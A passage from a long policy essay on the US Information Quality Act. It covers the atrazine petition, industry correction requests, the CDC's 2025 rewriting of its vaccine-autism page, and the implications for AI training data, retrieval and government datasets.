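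The petitioners' argument also excludes evidence that helped them. If results from unvalidated tests don't count, Syngenta's failures to find the effect don't count either, and the honest wording would be that nobody knows whether atrazine causes it. "No reliable evidence" is consistent with that, but most readers would take it as good news about atrazine.

The argument would have barred the EPA from attributing a hormonal effect to any chemical, not only atrazine, until the government finished validating its tests. Theo Colborn, a scientist who worked on hormone disruption, told Beyond Pesticides that the country would be lucky to have "one crude assay" ready within five years.

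### Whether the petition changed the decision

In 2003 the EPA decided to let atrazine stay on the market. It concluded that hormone disruption was not a "legitimate regulatory endpoint at this time", meaning it was not a kind of harm that could justify restricting a chemical. Beyond Pesticides, drawing on a *Washington Post* investigation, writes that the petition "resulted in" this conclusion and that the EPA's reason was the lack of an accepted test.

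That is very close to the petition's second argument, and the resemblance is the best evidence that the petition had some influence. The petition went out under other organisations' names, but Syngenta, atrazine's manufacturer, helped pay for it. Tim Pastoor, the company's head of human safety, said it did so through contributions to Multinational Business Services, another of Tozzi's firms. PR Watch's *Atrazine and the Roots of ALEC's State Data Quality Act* quotes the *Post* on this.

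But Syngenta had other ways to reach the EPA. A panel it funded had submitted studies directly to the agency. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chemical Industry Pressures EPA to Protect Herbicide, not Wildlife*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that sued over the approval, objected to what one of its scientists called a negotiated settlement without a "scientific rationale". The EPA could also have noticed on its own that it had no agreed test. In a statement hosted by Minnesota's agriculture department, the EPA said it had "carefully evaluated" the research on frogs and complained of "mischaracterizations" of its process.

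The petition probably helped put the validated-test argument before the EPA in a form the agency had to answer. But Beyond Pesticides offers neither an earlier draft in which the EPA was ready to restrict atrazine because of its hormonal effects nor a statement from an official that the petition changed the agency's mind. Without such evidence, it is unknown whether the EPA would have set tighter limits on atrazine if there had been no petition.

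The scientific dispute continued after the EPA concluded from further studies in 2007 that atrazine does not harm the sexual development of frogs. Science News' *Atrazine paper's challenge* covers criticism of a 2008 review of atrazine research by two ecologists, Jason Rohr and Krista McCoy. They disputed the review's accuracy and argued that its authors' direct or indirect funding from Syngenta was a conflict of interest that could create an "illusion of environmental safety". The company's money made it harder for outsiders to know how much weight to give either side's results, and a right to request corrections does little to solve that problem.

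### Jim Tozzi and his clients

Tozzi had been a senior regulatory official at OMB before becoming a lobbyist, and his businesses worked for chemical and tobacco companies. Scientific American's *A Regulation on Regulations* (2006) says that Tozzi wrote the Act. He reportedly told the *Post* that he slipped it into the spending bill without Congress's knowledge.

The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness gives a less dramatic history. It says the House acted on its recommendations in 1998 by including similar language in a report accompanying a spending bill. That report urged OMB to write data-quality rules, and the provision Congress passed in 2000 used almost the same language but made the rules mandatory. If this account is right, some people in Congress had seen most of the wording two years earlier, though that is much less scrutiny than a hearing or debate.

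Copeland and Simpson report that the Center has said trade associations and companies support it with money, services and finished work. The Center also drafted a model version of the Act for state legislatures. *Truth and Science Betrayed*, a 2005 paper by the law professor Thomas McGarity and others for the Center for Progressive Regulation, traces the law's origins to the tobacco industry.

Tozzi said the aim was to "regulate the regulators" by stopping agencies from releasing weak data. Mooney (2004), a journalist who wrote one of the first long articles on the Act, replied that most of the studies Tozzi and his allies challenged were "actually pretty reliable".

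The fact that a lobbyist wrote the Act helps to explain its design. The Act lets people request a correction once they have noticed a statement that affects them, and regulated companies employ staff to look for such statements. A law isn't bad just because a lobbyist wrote it, and companies can have good reasons to object to what a government says about their products.

### How many requests, and from whom

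Several organisations counted the requests, and their totals differ because they counted different things. OMB's first-year report covered thousands of requests but treated only about 35 as substantive and prompted by the Act. OMB said requests came from all parts of society but published no breakdown. OMB Watch, which counted 98, said nearly three-quarters came from industry. Shapiro (2005), a law professor testifying to Congress, put the share from regulated companies and their trade associations at 72 per cent.

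The *Washington Post* counted 39 petitions in the first 20 months, excluding requests to fix typographical and other narrow errors. Industry, business groups or their lobbyists had filed 32, and environmental or citizens' groups had filed seven. Agencies had granted five, all from industry. They had denied five, diverted five to other procedures and not yet decided 24.

The 2006 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the most useful of the early counts because it tracked requests to their outcomes. It found 80 substantive requests in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, counting three twice because the filers sent them to two agencies. Businesses and trade groups filed 44, nonprofit and advocacy groups 22, private citizens 10 and government bodies four. The GAO's 2015 review covered fiscal years 2010 to 2014 and used the requests that agencies posted on their websites, including minor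 ones.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total | From industry | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | Fiscal 2003 | Substantive requests prompted by the Act | 35 | Not given | No total given |
| OMB Watch | Fiscal 2003 | Challenges, by its own definition | 98 | Nearly three-quarters | Not compared here |
| *Washington Post* | First 20 months | Petitions, without narrow corrections | 39 | 32 | 5, with 24 pending |
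| GAO, 2006 | Fiscal 2003–04 | Substantive requests | 80 | 44 | 22, with 10 pending |
| GAO, 2015 | Fiscal 2010–14 | All requests posted online | 87 | At least 13 | 26, with 2 pending |

The last row can't show whether industry's share rose or fell, because the GAO counted trade associations and advocacy organisations together. That category filed 50 of the 87 requests and includes both the Western Energy Alliance, which represents oil and gas companies, and the Washington Area Bicyclist Association. Individual businesses filed 13, private citizens 16 and local governments six. The GAO could not identify who filed the other two.

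The fall in the number of requests is clearer. Agencies received about 40 substantive requests a year in 2003 and 2004. The later yearly totals were 26, 16, 15, 17 and 13, and only 66 of those 87 requests challenged data or how an agency had interpreted them. Most of the rest asked agencies to fix things like typing errors. The later figures are somewhat too low because some agencies had not posted every request. The Department of Agriculture, for example, had posted three but reported eight to OMB. Even so, the procedure had become a minor one. A former head of the OMB office that oversees the Act told the GAO that the Act lost most of its momentum when courts refused to review agencies' decisions.

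In both GAO reviews, about three in ten decided requests led to some change, but complainants won less often than that. In the later period, agencies made 11 full corrections and 15 partial ones, and a partial correction typically clarified the wording without changing the disputed data.

Appeals also became less likely to succeed. Of 39 appeals in the first two years, eight produced a change. Businesses filed 25 of the 39 and won changes in four, while private citizens filed seven and won changes in three. None of the 19 appeals in the later period had led to a correction by November 2015, though two were still pending. The Post's early finding that only industry had succeeded did not last. However, these numbers are too small to show that citizens succeeded at a higher rate because they had better cases.

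### The chemical industry and the cancer list

One publication attracted a cluster of requests from industry. The *Report on Carcinogens* is the federal list of substances that are known, or reasonably expected, to cause cancer in people. The National Toxicology Program prepares it, and a listing can prompt regulation, lawsuits and lost sales. HHS's *Year-End Information Quality Report*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, records several attempts to change entries or stop them from being added:

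- Nickel producers challenged the published entries on nickel in April 2003. The programme refused in October, and they appealed. They got the answer to their appeal in October 2004, more than 18 months after they first wrote.
- A committee of the American Chemistry Council asked the programme to delete information about cancer from its profile of vinyl chloride.
- Another of the council's committees asked it to cancel an advisory committee's vote on naphthalene, withdraw a background document and hold two meetings again.
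- Tozzi and several growers' associations objected to a notice that the programme might review atrazine. They asked it to withdraw the part about atrazine and, in a separate request, the whole notice until it had settled its procedures.

The naphthalene and atrazine requests show how much a "correction" could cover. The programme had not yet decided to list naphthalene, and had only announced a possible review of atrazine. Some of the objections may have been sound, since a misleading notice can damage a product before anyone has reviewed the science. But the remedy in both cases was to stop or repeat a step in the government's work.

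Other companies made similar requests. McNeil, whose products contain the painkiller acetaminophen, asked the Food and Drug Administration to halt an advertising campaign about the safe use of painkillers because it made acetaminophen look less safe than rival drugs. The agency refused, saying that experts had developed the campaign and that the agency had tested the material with members of the public.

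Companies kept using the procedure after most of the early enthusiasm had gone. In 2017 Denka, which makes synthetic rubber in Louisiana, asked the EPA to correct its 2010 assessment of chloroprene, a chemical used to make the rubber. The agency considers chloroprene likely to cause cancer in humans. It refused the request in 2018 and refused again in 2022, after Denka had proposed a different way of using experiments on mice to estimate the risk to people.

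### Requests that were right

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that represents government workers, had the best-known success by a petitioner outside industry. In May 2004 it and a federal employee challenged documents the Fish and Wildlife Service used to protect the endangered Florida panther. They said the agency had relied on research with known errors about where panthers lived and how many there were. Some of the research had passed peer review, so the agency could have presumed it was objective.

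The service took two months to answer the request and more than seven months to decide the appeal. In March 2005 it suspended its draft conservation strategy, corrected other documents and issued a revised panther section of its recovery plan for public comment. According to In These Times' *Lobbying for Cancer*, the bad analyses had inflated the estimated panther population. An error like that can make an endangered animal look safer than it is, so the request improved the government's evidence and helped the panther.

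In another case, the complainant seems to have had both an interest in the correction and a valid objection. The National Institute on Aging had told the public that smokeless tobacco was no safer than cigarettes. In March 2004 the National Legal and Policy Center, which HHS classed as a public interest group, objected that smoking is considerably more dangerous. The institute declined to say that smoking is more dangerous, but it removed the comparison and wrote that smokeless products "are not safe". The old statement was misleading, but rejecting every request that helped an industry would have left it in place, because tobacco companies were the obvious commercial beneficiaries of its removal.

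The Washington Area Bicyclist Association also got a correction. It objected to the government's claim that helmets prevent 85 per cent of head injuries, and in 2013 federal agencies agreed to stop using the figure.

Other requests achieved less. The Environmental Working Group wrote to the Food and Drug Administration in December 2003 that the agency's draft advice on mercury in fish did not protect pregnant women and young children enough, and the agency replied in February 2005. A private citizen asked HHS to remove alternative-medicine organisations from a health website because they did not meet the site's own selection criteria.

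Americans for Safe Access, a patients' group, asked HHS to correct its statements that cannabis has no accepted medical use. Tozzi supported the effort and cited a National Academy of Sciences report that had found benefits. He told Scientific American that judges might be more sympathetic to cancer patients than to the Salt Institute. Sean Moulton of OMB Watch said industry was "hiding behind sick people". Both accounts of the strategy may be true, but they don't affect whether the government's statement was accurate. HHS refused the request, and the group's lawsuit failed like the others.

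### Doubt and delay

Critics think the Act gives companies a way to manufacture doubt, which means exaggerating the ordinary uncertainty in science until it looks like a reason not to act. The epidemiologist David Michaels made this practice widely known in *Doubt Is Their Product*. McGarity makes the argument most precisely. Regulators usually decide by the weight of the evidence, considering many imperfect studies together. The United States banned DDT while scientists still had doubts about its role in the decline of birds, and it regulated asbestos and vinyl chloride before their full effects were known. A company can use a correction request to challenge the studies one at a time and point out a real flaw in each. If the agency drops every flawed study, it may have no evidence left, even though the studies together made a good case.

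This seems right about atrazine, where the petition asked the EPA to disregard a whole class of evidence. A settlement over climate science is another example. The Competitive Enterprise Institute sued over a federal climate assessment in 2003 and dropped the case when the White House science office offered a disclaimer saying that the assessment had not been reviewed under the office's data-quality standards. The disclaimer gave opponents of climate policy an official caveat to quote without anyone having to identify an error in the assessment.

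In *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, Wagner argues that people who propose a reform should show that there is a problem, and that nobody did so before Congress passed the Act. The panther, tobacco and helmet cases show that agencies do publish bad information, but these cases came to light after the Act passed, and a few examples over many years can't show how common bad information is.

Supporters reply that the Act requires very little. Greenwood (2005), a lawyer for a coalition of businesses, calls it a "logical extension" of earlier laws on government information. The flood of petitions that opponents predicted never came, and agencies refused most of the petitions they received. Even the Center for Progressive Reform (2006), in a paper by Clune, Sidney Shapiro and Rena Steinzor, concedes that agencies had "so far resisted" what it considers abuse. It is hard to argue that the Act crippled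 agencies if they rejected nearly every petition.

The critics' better argument is that requests took a long time to handle. Agencies took anywhere from a month to more than two years to settle substantive ones. In March 2004, a group of property associations asked the EPA to correct one statement about whether a way of billing tenants for water encourages them to save it. The request occupied scientists, managers and a panel of three senior executives for almost 15 months, though part of that time was spent waiting for a study already under way. The EPA changed nothing. Officials at four agencies put the cost of handling such requests at "many thousands of dollars", but the officials in charge of the Act generally said it was not a great burden. The GAO could not determine how large the burden was because nobody had recorded the hours or money spent.

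A slow reply mostly hurts the complainant, however. The public suffers if a useful rule arrives late, and there is little direct evidence that this happened. Only 16 requests in the first two years concerned rules, and agencies treated 10 of them as ordinary public comments. But the GAO warned that a request filed before the formal process begins could affect when an agency starts to write a rule, or whether it does. That kind of delay would be nearly impossible to detect, because an official who decides that a topic is too much trouble issues no refusal that could be counted. The low number of requests is therefore weaker evidence for the Act's defenders than it first appears.

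On balance, the statistics fit the criticism that the Act gave well-funded objectors one more place to object, and that it may have mattered most in a few cases, like atrazine, where the science was new and a lot of money was at stake. They do not support the stronger claim that the Act halted regulation.

### The errors that nobody reports

The charge of abuse concerns the requests people filed. A correction system can do just as badly because of the requests that nobody files. Suppose a person has a chance $p$ of winning a correction, would gain $b$ from it and would have to spend $c$ in time and fees. Filing makes sense for that person when

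$$p \times b > c$$

This formula leaves out the harm that the error does to everybody else. A company will hire a lawyer if a mistake costs it a million dollars, but if a mistake costs ten million people a dollar each, probably nobody will ask for a correction, even though the total harm is ten times as large. Some errors also benefit the people who are best placed to spot them. If the EPA had understated the effect of atrazine on frogs, Syngenta would have had no reason to help finance a petition about it.

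Advocacy groups fill part of this gap. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility filed six requests to five agencies between 2010 and 2014. Enthusiasts also file requests. The National Archives made corrections or clarifications in response to 16 of 20 early requests, and the reported errors included the wrong birthday for a nineteenth-century West Point cadet and misidentified people in a photograph of President Nixon with Elvis Presley. These requests took little effort to file, and the facts were easy to check. Few people will challenge a toxicology assessment, which takes expertise to read and months to argue about.

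Agencies may not find the errors either. *Government Misinformation Platforms*, an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, shows that the government often publishes information from private parties without reviewing it. Readers trust this information because it appears under the government's name, and they keep some of that trust even when told explicitly that nobody has checked it.

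The EPA was still distributing 1986 advice on protecting car mechanics from asbestos when an attorney asked it to stop or to say that the science was out of date. The agency answered that it was already working on an update and would add a note saying so. Its staff evidently knew the advice needed revising, but the agency promised readers a warning only after someone complained. Elsewhere in the legal system, mistakes also often stay in the record after they have been widely acknowledged.

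A law that relied on complaints to improve AI training data would have a worse version of this problem. Hardly anyone reads a training collection, so people are less likely to notice a mistake there than on a web page, and a person harmed by a model's answer usually can't tell which document contributed to it. The complaints that did arrive would come disproportionately from people and companies that monitor what others write about them.

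Some of those complaints would be justified. But a manufacturer could repeat the atrazine argument and ask a developer to remove every study that used an unvalidated test. Each deletion could be defended as an improvement in quality, but if the developer agreed and kept the manufacturer's own reassuring statements, the model would learn from data that made the product look safer than the evidence warranted.

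## The 2025 rewriting of a US government page on vaccines and autism

The atrazine petitioners were outsiders whom the EPA was free to refuse, but in November 2025 the leaders of a federal department invoked the Act themselves to withdraw a well-known public health statement. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, had told the public for years that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November its website began describing that statement as a violation of the "Data Quality Act", another name for the Act.

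### The old wording and the new

The page used to state that studies had shown "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", and that no vaccine ingredient had a known link either. The new text calls the old claim "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes both versions.

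CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* presents the change as a legal duty. According to the page, past reviews found no studies showing that several vaccines given to infants do not cause autism, and "hence the CDC was in violation of the DQA". The page mentions no request for correction, OMB finding or court ruling to support that conclusion. The department did not need the Act to make the change, because an agency can revise its own website at any time. Citing the Act mainly served to suggest that the old statement had been unlawful.

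*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, a CBS News report, cites CDC officials as saying that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, devised the new text and then instructed an employee in the acting CDC director's office to post it. Until then, the agency had changed the page only after consulting its specialists in immunisation and developmental disabilities. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had personally ordered the change. The department's communications director, Andrew Nixon, called it "a common-sense update" in line with "transparency and gold standard science".

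The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", remained with an asterisk, but the text under it rejected that claim. According to a footnote, the heading stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair was Bill Cassidy, a Republican physician whose support had helped Kennedy win confirmation. Kennedy had promised him not to remove such statements.

### From "not ruled out" to "not evidence-based"

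Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have found no link between vaccines and autism in 40 high-quality studies involving 5.6 million people, according to CIDRAP. The 1998 paper that started the controversy was fraudulent, and the journal retracted it.

No study of this kind can exclude every possible effect. It compares how common autism is in two groups of children, and chance makes the groups differ slightly even if the vaccine does nothing. Suppose each group has $n$ children and a share $p$ of the unvaccinated ones are autistic. The smallest difference $d$ that the study would usually detect is roughly

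$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

"Usually" here means four times out of five, at the standard 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If $p$ is 2 per cent, a study with 10,000 children in each group would usually detect a relative increase of 28 per cent. With 100,000 in each group it would detect an increase of 9 per cent, and with a million about 3 per cent. The smallest increase a study would usually detect shrinks as the study grows, but never reaches zero.

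The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The science wasn't settled. The CDC finally admitted it* makes the most reasonable defence of the new page. It argues that the main studies could detect only moderate to large increases in risk, so the CDC had claimed more than they demonstrated. This argument has some merit, since "Studies have found no link" would have been more careful than saying that studies had shown there is none. But the natural remedy would have been to tell parents how large an effect the studies exclude, and the department did not do that.

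According to the rewritten page, the conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism is not based on evidence, because nobody has excluded every possible effect. But no safety claim has ever met that standard. For example, nobody has excluded a very small effect of car seats on autism. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told CBS News that researchers can't run a study to prove that one thing does not cause another, but that they have a "mountain of studies" exonerating vaccines.

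Officials set the standard of proof so high that evidence of safety no longer counted, much as the atrazine petitioners had done with evidence of harm. Both groups could present the result as scientific caution.

OMB's 2002 definition of objectivity does not support the higher standard, because it requires accuracy, reliability and lack of bias, not certainty. Even the stricter test for influential information allows a margin of error. An outsider seeking to have the old statement withdrawn would also have had to rebut the presumption that peer-reviewed results are objective, whereas the secretary could order the change without doing so.

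### Where the department had a point, and what it left out

The evidence is uneven across vaccines. In a 2012 report, the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government, called the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A federal health research agency repeated that judgment in 2014 and 2021. The new page reports these judgments correctly. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR), the Institute concluded in the same report that the evidence favoured rejecting a causal link, and the department concedes on the page that reviewers found strong evidence of no association.

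A correction could have made a firm statement about MMR and a more cautious one about individual vaccines that researchers have studied less. The department instead declared the general statement unfounded, including the part that its own summary supports.

The page's choice of studies is harder to defend. The Atlanta Voice notes that it leaves out a Danish study whose researchers wrote that it "strongly supports" the conclusion that MMR does not raise the risk of autism. The department does mention a 2025 Danish study of aluminium, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to several infant vaccines. That study examined 50 disorders, including autism, and found no link with any of them. The department set aside this overall finding and highlighted a supplementary result, a 67 per cent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to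 2018. If aluminium had no effect, 50 tests at the 5 per cent threshold would still produce two or three "significant" results on average, and dividing the children by year of birth makes such false positives more likely. A result like this may justify another study, but it is weak evidence by itself.

The department also applied its standards unevenly. It discounted the MMR studies partly because they were observational, meaning that researchers compared children's records and did not assign anyone to a vaccine. But the evidence it offered on the other side was also observational, and weaker. For example, one survey found a threefold risk of parent-reported autism among boys who had the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month. According to Larson (2025), a toxicologist who asked the CDC to take the page down, that survey included 33 autistic children, nine of whom had received the vaccine.

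The page's own evidence contradicts its accusation that authorities "ignored" the studies supporting a link. Further down, the department describes how official reviewers examined two such studies and explained why they gave them little weight. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), a fact check from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reaches the same overall conclusion, that the revised page is the misleading one.

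### The Gold Standard Science order

The phrase "gold standard science" in Nixon's statement comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025). The order defines it as science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative across disciplines, sceptical of its findings and assumptions, built around falsifiable hypotheses, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to any of these goals. The order gave the White House science office 30 days to turn them into guidance, and gave agencies another 60 days to report what they had done.

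The administration's case for the order is that agencies had lost the public's trust and partly deserved to. Its examples are:

- The CDC's guidance on reopening schools during the COVID-19 pandemic incorporated edits from a teachers' union, and many schools stayed at least partly closed.
- The National Marine Fisheries Service based a decision about lobster fishing on a worst-case projection for right whales that it thought was "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the decision.
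- Agencies used a climate scenario that assumed the world would burn more coal than estimates suggest anyone can recover.

The whale example is the strongest because a court examined it. It also shows that existing law could correct a misuse of science when the agency's decision had legal consequences for someone. The examples do not include the CDC's old statement about autism.

Several of the order's rules would have counted against the new autism page. Employees must follow a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, judging each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance and then combining it with the rest. McGarity had defended that method against companies that attack studies one at a time. Employees must also communicate the degree of any uncertainty, but a parent can't tell from "not ruled out" whether the remaining doubt concerns a doubling of the risk or a change too small for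 a study of a million children to detect.

Much therefore depends on who applies the rules. Each agency head must designate a "senior appointee" to run the process for judging alleged violations. The order defines this as a presidential appointee, someone performing the duties of one, or a non-career member of the senior civil service. The appointee "may consult" officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process, but doesn't have to. The process must provide for correcting scientific information "consistent with the requirements and procedures" of the Act. The appointee may also refer employees for discipline if they have broken agency policy as well as the order. Unless another law requires otherwise, this process is the only way to address an alleged violation, and the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

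The order also directs agencies to review their actions from 20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025, the previous president's term. If its only purpose were to improve the quality of science, there would have been no reason to limit the review to those years.

There is a serious argument for giving this job to appointees. Agency scientists can be wrong or defensive about their own work, as the slow and grudging answers to many requests for correction showed, and voters can't remove them as they can a president. But presidential elections come every four years and depend on many other issues, and an appointee who rules against the secretary risks being dismissed long before the next one. Two former CDC officials described the rewriting of the autism page as scientists losing their place in the process. One of them, former chief medical officer Debra Houry, told CIDRAP that without science in scientific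 information "you get ideology".

Critics can also point to the department's wider work on autism. In April 2025 Kennedy announced a large research effort into the causes of autism, promised results by September, and hired David Geier, who had repeatedly claimed a link with vaccines, to lead it. The new page criticizes how reviewers treated certain studies, and Geier co-wrote one of them. His appointment is hard to reconcile with a standard of science "without conflicts of interest". *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that this closed-door research had yet to produce evidence linking vaccines to autism. Trump had meanwhile blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to them.

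### The complaints, and who judged them

At least two people used the Act to challenge the new page, both writing on 23 November 2025, four days after the change. Ivey (2025) asked the CDC to delete a single sentence about authorities ignoring studies, because reviewers had examined the 1998 paper thoroughly and rejected it. The procedure handles narrow factual claims like this one best.

Larson's request was far more ambitious. It made 24 numbered objections and demanded that the CDC remove the whole page. Some of the objections are very good. Larson found that 77 parents answered the survey behind the statement that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children blame vaccines, so "half" means about 42 people. The department had also argued that Danish studies may not apply in the United States because the vaccination schedules differ. Larson compared the schedules for MMR and found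 them nearly the same, with a first dose at 15 months in Denmark and at 12 to 15 months in the United States. A few objections are mistaken. Larson looked for the 67 per cent figure in the wrong supplementary chart, and wrongly claimed that "mitochondrial disorders" is not a medical term.

Larson was also angry at having to carry the "burden of proof" when the people who wrote the page had not met it. The Act places that burden on the challenger, who had usually been a company objecting to a government warning. Here an individual scientist had to prove a cabinet department wrong, and the department would decide whether the proof was good enough.

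HHS's *Information Quality Guidelines* put an office of the department in charge of complaints, so the secretary who ordered the new text also heads the organisation that hears objections to it. Vought's 2019 memorandum provides for separate staff to handle appeals and for OMB to review draft replies, but these safeguards don't help much here because everyone involved still answers to the secretary or the president.

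The procedure was also slow. In a letter of 15 May 2026, the CDC (2026) told Ivey that it had missed its goal of answering within 60 days and expected to reply by 15 July. Ivey's request, which concerned one sentence, had by then been pending for 173 days, beyond the memorandum's 120-day limit. The NIH, another part of the department, took 57 days to tell the campaign group White Coat Waste that its January 2026 request would need more time, according to HHS (2026).

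An agency that delays may never have to rule on a request. In April 2026, CDC official Molinari (2026) responded to two requests about COVID-19 guidance that a professor had sent in October and November 2024. The agency had changed the guidance in the meantime, so Molinari declared the requests closed and invited the professor to file new ones. An agency shouldn't have to correct text that no longer exists, but closing requests for this reason lets officials avoid deciding whether a complaint was right by editing the page often enough.

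Anyone who sued under the Act to restore the old wording would face the salt ruling, which holds that the Act gives outsiders no rights. Other parts of the administration's vaccine policy have reached the courts. More than a dozen states have challenged Kennedy's vaccine decisions, and a court blocked the people he chose for an advisory panel, according to headlines collected by Viral Truths, a vaccine information site. A retraction duty like the one in the *Dreamland* case would have let a judge ask for the record behind the page, including which scientists had reviewed it. The judge could have done this without ruling on what causes autism.

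Members of Congress and medical groups took a political route. The Office of Rep. Schrier (2025) published a letter to Kennedy two days after the change, and the NFID (2025), a foundation for the prevention of infectious diseases, led a joint letter to the Senate health committee the following week. The only visible change came from that committee, where Cassidy was deciding in July 2026 whether to support Erica Schwartz, the president's nominee for CDC director. The CDC then replaced the footnote about the agreement with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, which was more than anyone had obtained through the correction procedure by then. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports that Cassidy called the replacement a "sign of good faith" and backed the nominee.

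The main text did not change. In September 2026, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* still included the claim about the Act and the sentence Ivey wanted removed. The page had become harder to understand in one respect, because the new footnote no longer explained why the heading contradicted the text.

### What an AI system takes from the page

A rewritten page can reach an AI system in two ways. The developer may include it in training data, or the system may retrieve it by searching for relevant pages when a user asks a question and giving the model their text.

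The new page is one of a great many documents in a training collection, which will probably also include medical papers that found no link, news stories that quote the new wording and call it false, and copies of the old page. Schrier's letter links to one such copy on a separate website. A model trained on this collection would probably still answer that vaccines do not cause autism. It is more likely to misstate the CDC's position, because the phrase "according to the CDC" is followed by opposite claims in documents from before and after November 2025, and many of these documents have no clear date.

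Retrieval is the more immediate worry, since a system may draw on only a few pages for each answer. A government web address is an obvious sign of reliability, and for years it was a good one on this subject. Many systems cut pages into short passages before searching them, which might separate this page's heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", from the text that disputes it. Two parents who phrase the question differently could then get opposite answers that both cite the CDC.

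A researcher could measure the retrieval effect by asking one system the same questions twice, first with the old page in its index and then with the new one, and comparing the answers. The effect on training is harder to isolate because few people can afford to retrain a large model to test a single page, although researchers have run smaller experiments with false medical text.

A developer could limit the damage by recording when it collected each official page and keeping the earlier versions. These provenance records would show that the CDC had reversed itself, but someone would still have to choose which version the model should treat as reliable. If a law presumed that official publications met its quality standard, the model's correct answer about vaccines would have counted as a defect from 19 November 2025. The administration's order on ideological neutrality in the AI that agencies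 buy raises a similar difficulty, because officials have to judge what counts as neutral.

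## Extending the Act to federal datasets and the AI that agencies build or buy

The CDC's page can affect AI systems that private companies build. Agencies also train and buy models themselves, use them to write reports, and publish datasets that others use to train models. The Act already covers some of this, and there have been several attempts to extend it further.

### What the Act reaches now

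The Act applies when an agency disseminates information, whether or not AI is involved. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs publishes patient records with the names removed. The Act covers that dataset, and an affected person can request a correction. If the department instead uses the records only to train a diagnostic model for its own doctors, the Act doesn't apply, even though errors in them might do patients more harm.

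Vought's 2019 memorandum applied the guidelines to information created with AI, so a public report written with AI must meet the same standards as any other. The best-known test case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. A presidential commission chaired by Kennedy released it on 22 May 2025, the day before Trump signed the Gold Standard Science order. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the sources it cited did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, said the paper wasn't real. The *Washington Post* then found "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools, in some of the references' web addresses. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version.

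A citation to a nonexistent study clearly fails OMB's definition of objectivity, which requires agencies to identify their sources, whether an AI or an employee made it up. It is less clear whether the commission counts as an agency. The Act borrows its list of agencies from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which includes the Executive Office of the President. But the Freedom of Information Act also names that office, and courts have held that the president's closest advisers are not an "agency" under it. A government lawyer could argue the same for a commission that advises the president. That argument would not protect a department that republished the report as its own.

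The journalists got a correction within a day, while the 2019 memorandum gives agencies 120 days to answer a request. Neither the journalists' reporting nor a formal request changes the model that probably produced the false references. Better training data might not have prevented the errors. A model trained only on real citations can still invent one, because it generates probable text, such as a plausible author beside a plausible title.

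It is less clear whether the Act covers chatbots on government websites. An agency that offers one initiates the distribution of information to the public, which fits OMB's definition of dissemination. But OMB excluded letters to individuals, and a chatbot's answer to one person's question is much like a letter. There is also no fixed page to correct, since the next person to ask may get a different answer.

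### Stumborg's proposal to cover all federal data

In *See You in a Month* (2019), Michael Stumborg proposed that Congress apply the Act's quality rules to all federal data, published or not. He is a research scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research centre that works for the Navy, and was answering a call for ideas from a national commission on AI and security. He wrote that analysts spend up to 80 per cent of their time finding data, getting permission to use them and cleaning them.

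One of his examples is the reports that bomb-disposal technicians write about the devices they disarm. A technician often has no time to record the details on the spot and writes them up after a twelve-hour patrol in extreme heat. Technicians also rarely see the problems that missing details cause later. The resulting datasets can be too small and too uncertain in quality for machine learning.

Rules against this already existed. Defense Department policy required data to be trustworthy and accessible, and required the department's comptroller to block money for programmes that didn't comply. But the department had no procedure for reporting those programmes to the comptroller, and none of the colleagues Stumborg asked had ever seen one lose its funding. The policy also set no measurable standard. Stumborg compared it to a road sign that says "slow" instead of giving a speed limit, which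 would make a speeding ticket easy to contest. He wanted OMB to write "clear, binding, and quantifiable" definitions of utility, objectivity and integrity that each agency could adapt, and Congress to define who counts as affected and which scientific information counts as influential.

Stumborg gave a good example of why the definitions matter. The Department of Homeland Security had announced that it was neither producing nor sponsoring any "influential scientific information" at the time. He took this to mean that the department had exempted itself from the Act, which goes too far, because the basic standard still applies to everything it disseminates. But a department can avoid the most demanding part of the Act, the stricter tests for influential information, by declaring that it produces and sponsors none.

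A measurable definition is quite practical for simple facts. Suppose a share $e$ of the records in a dataset are wrong, and an inspector checks $n$ of them at random. The chance of finding no errors at all is

$$(1-e)^n$$

An inspector who checks 299 randomly chosen records and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because at a 1 per cent error rate the chance of finding none would be just under 5 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 records, again with no errors.

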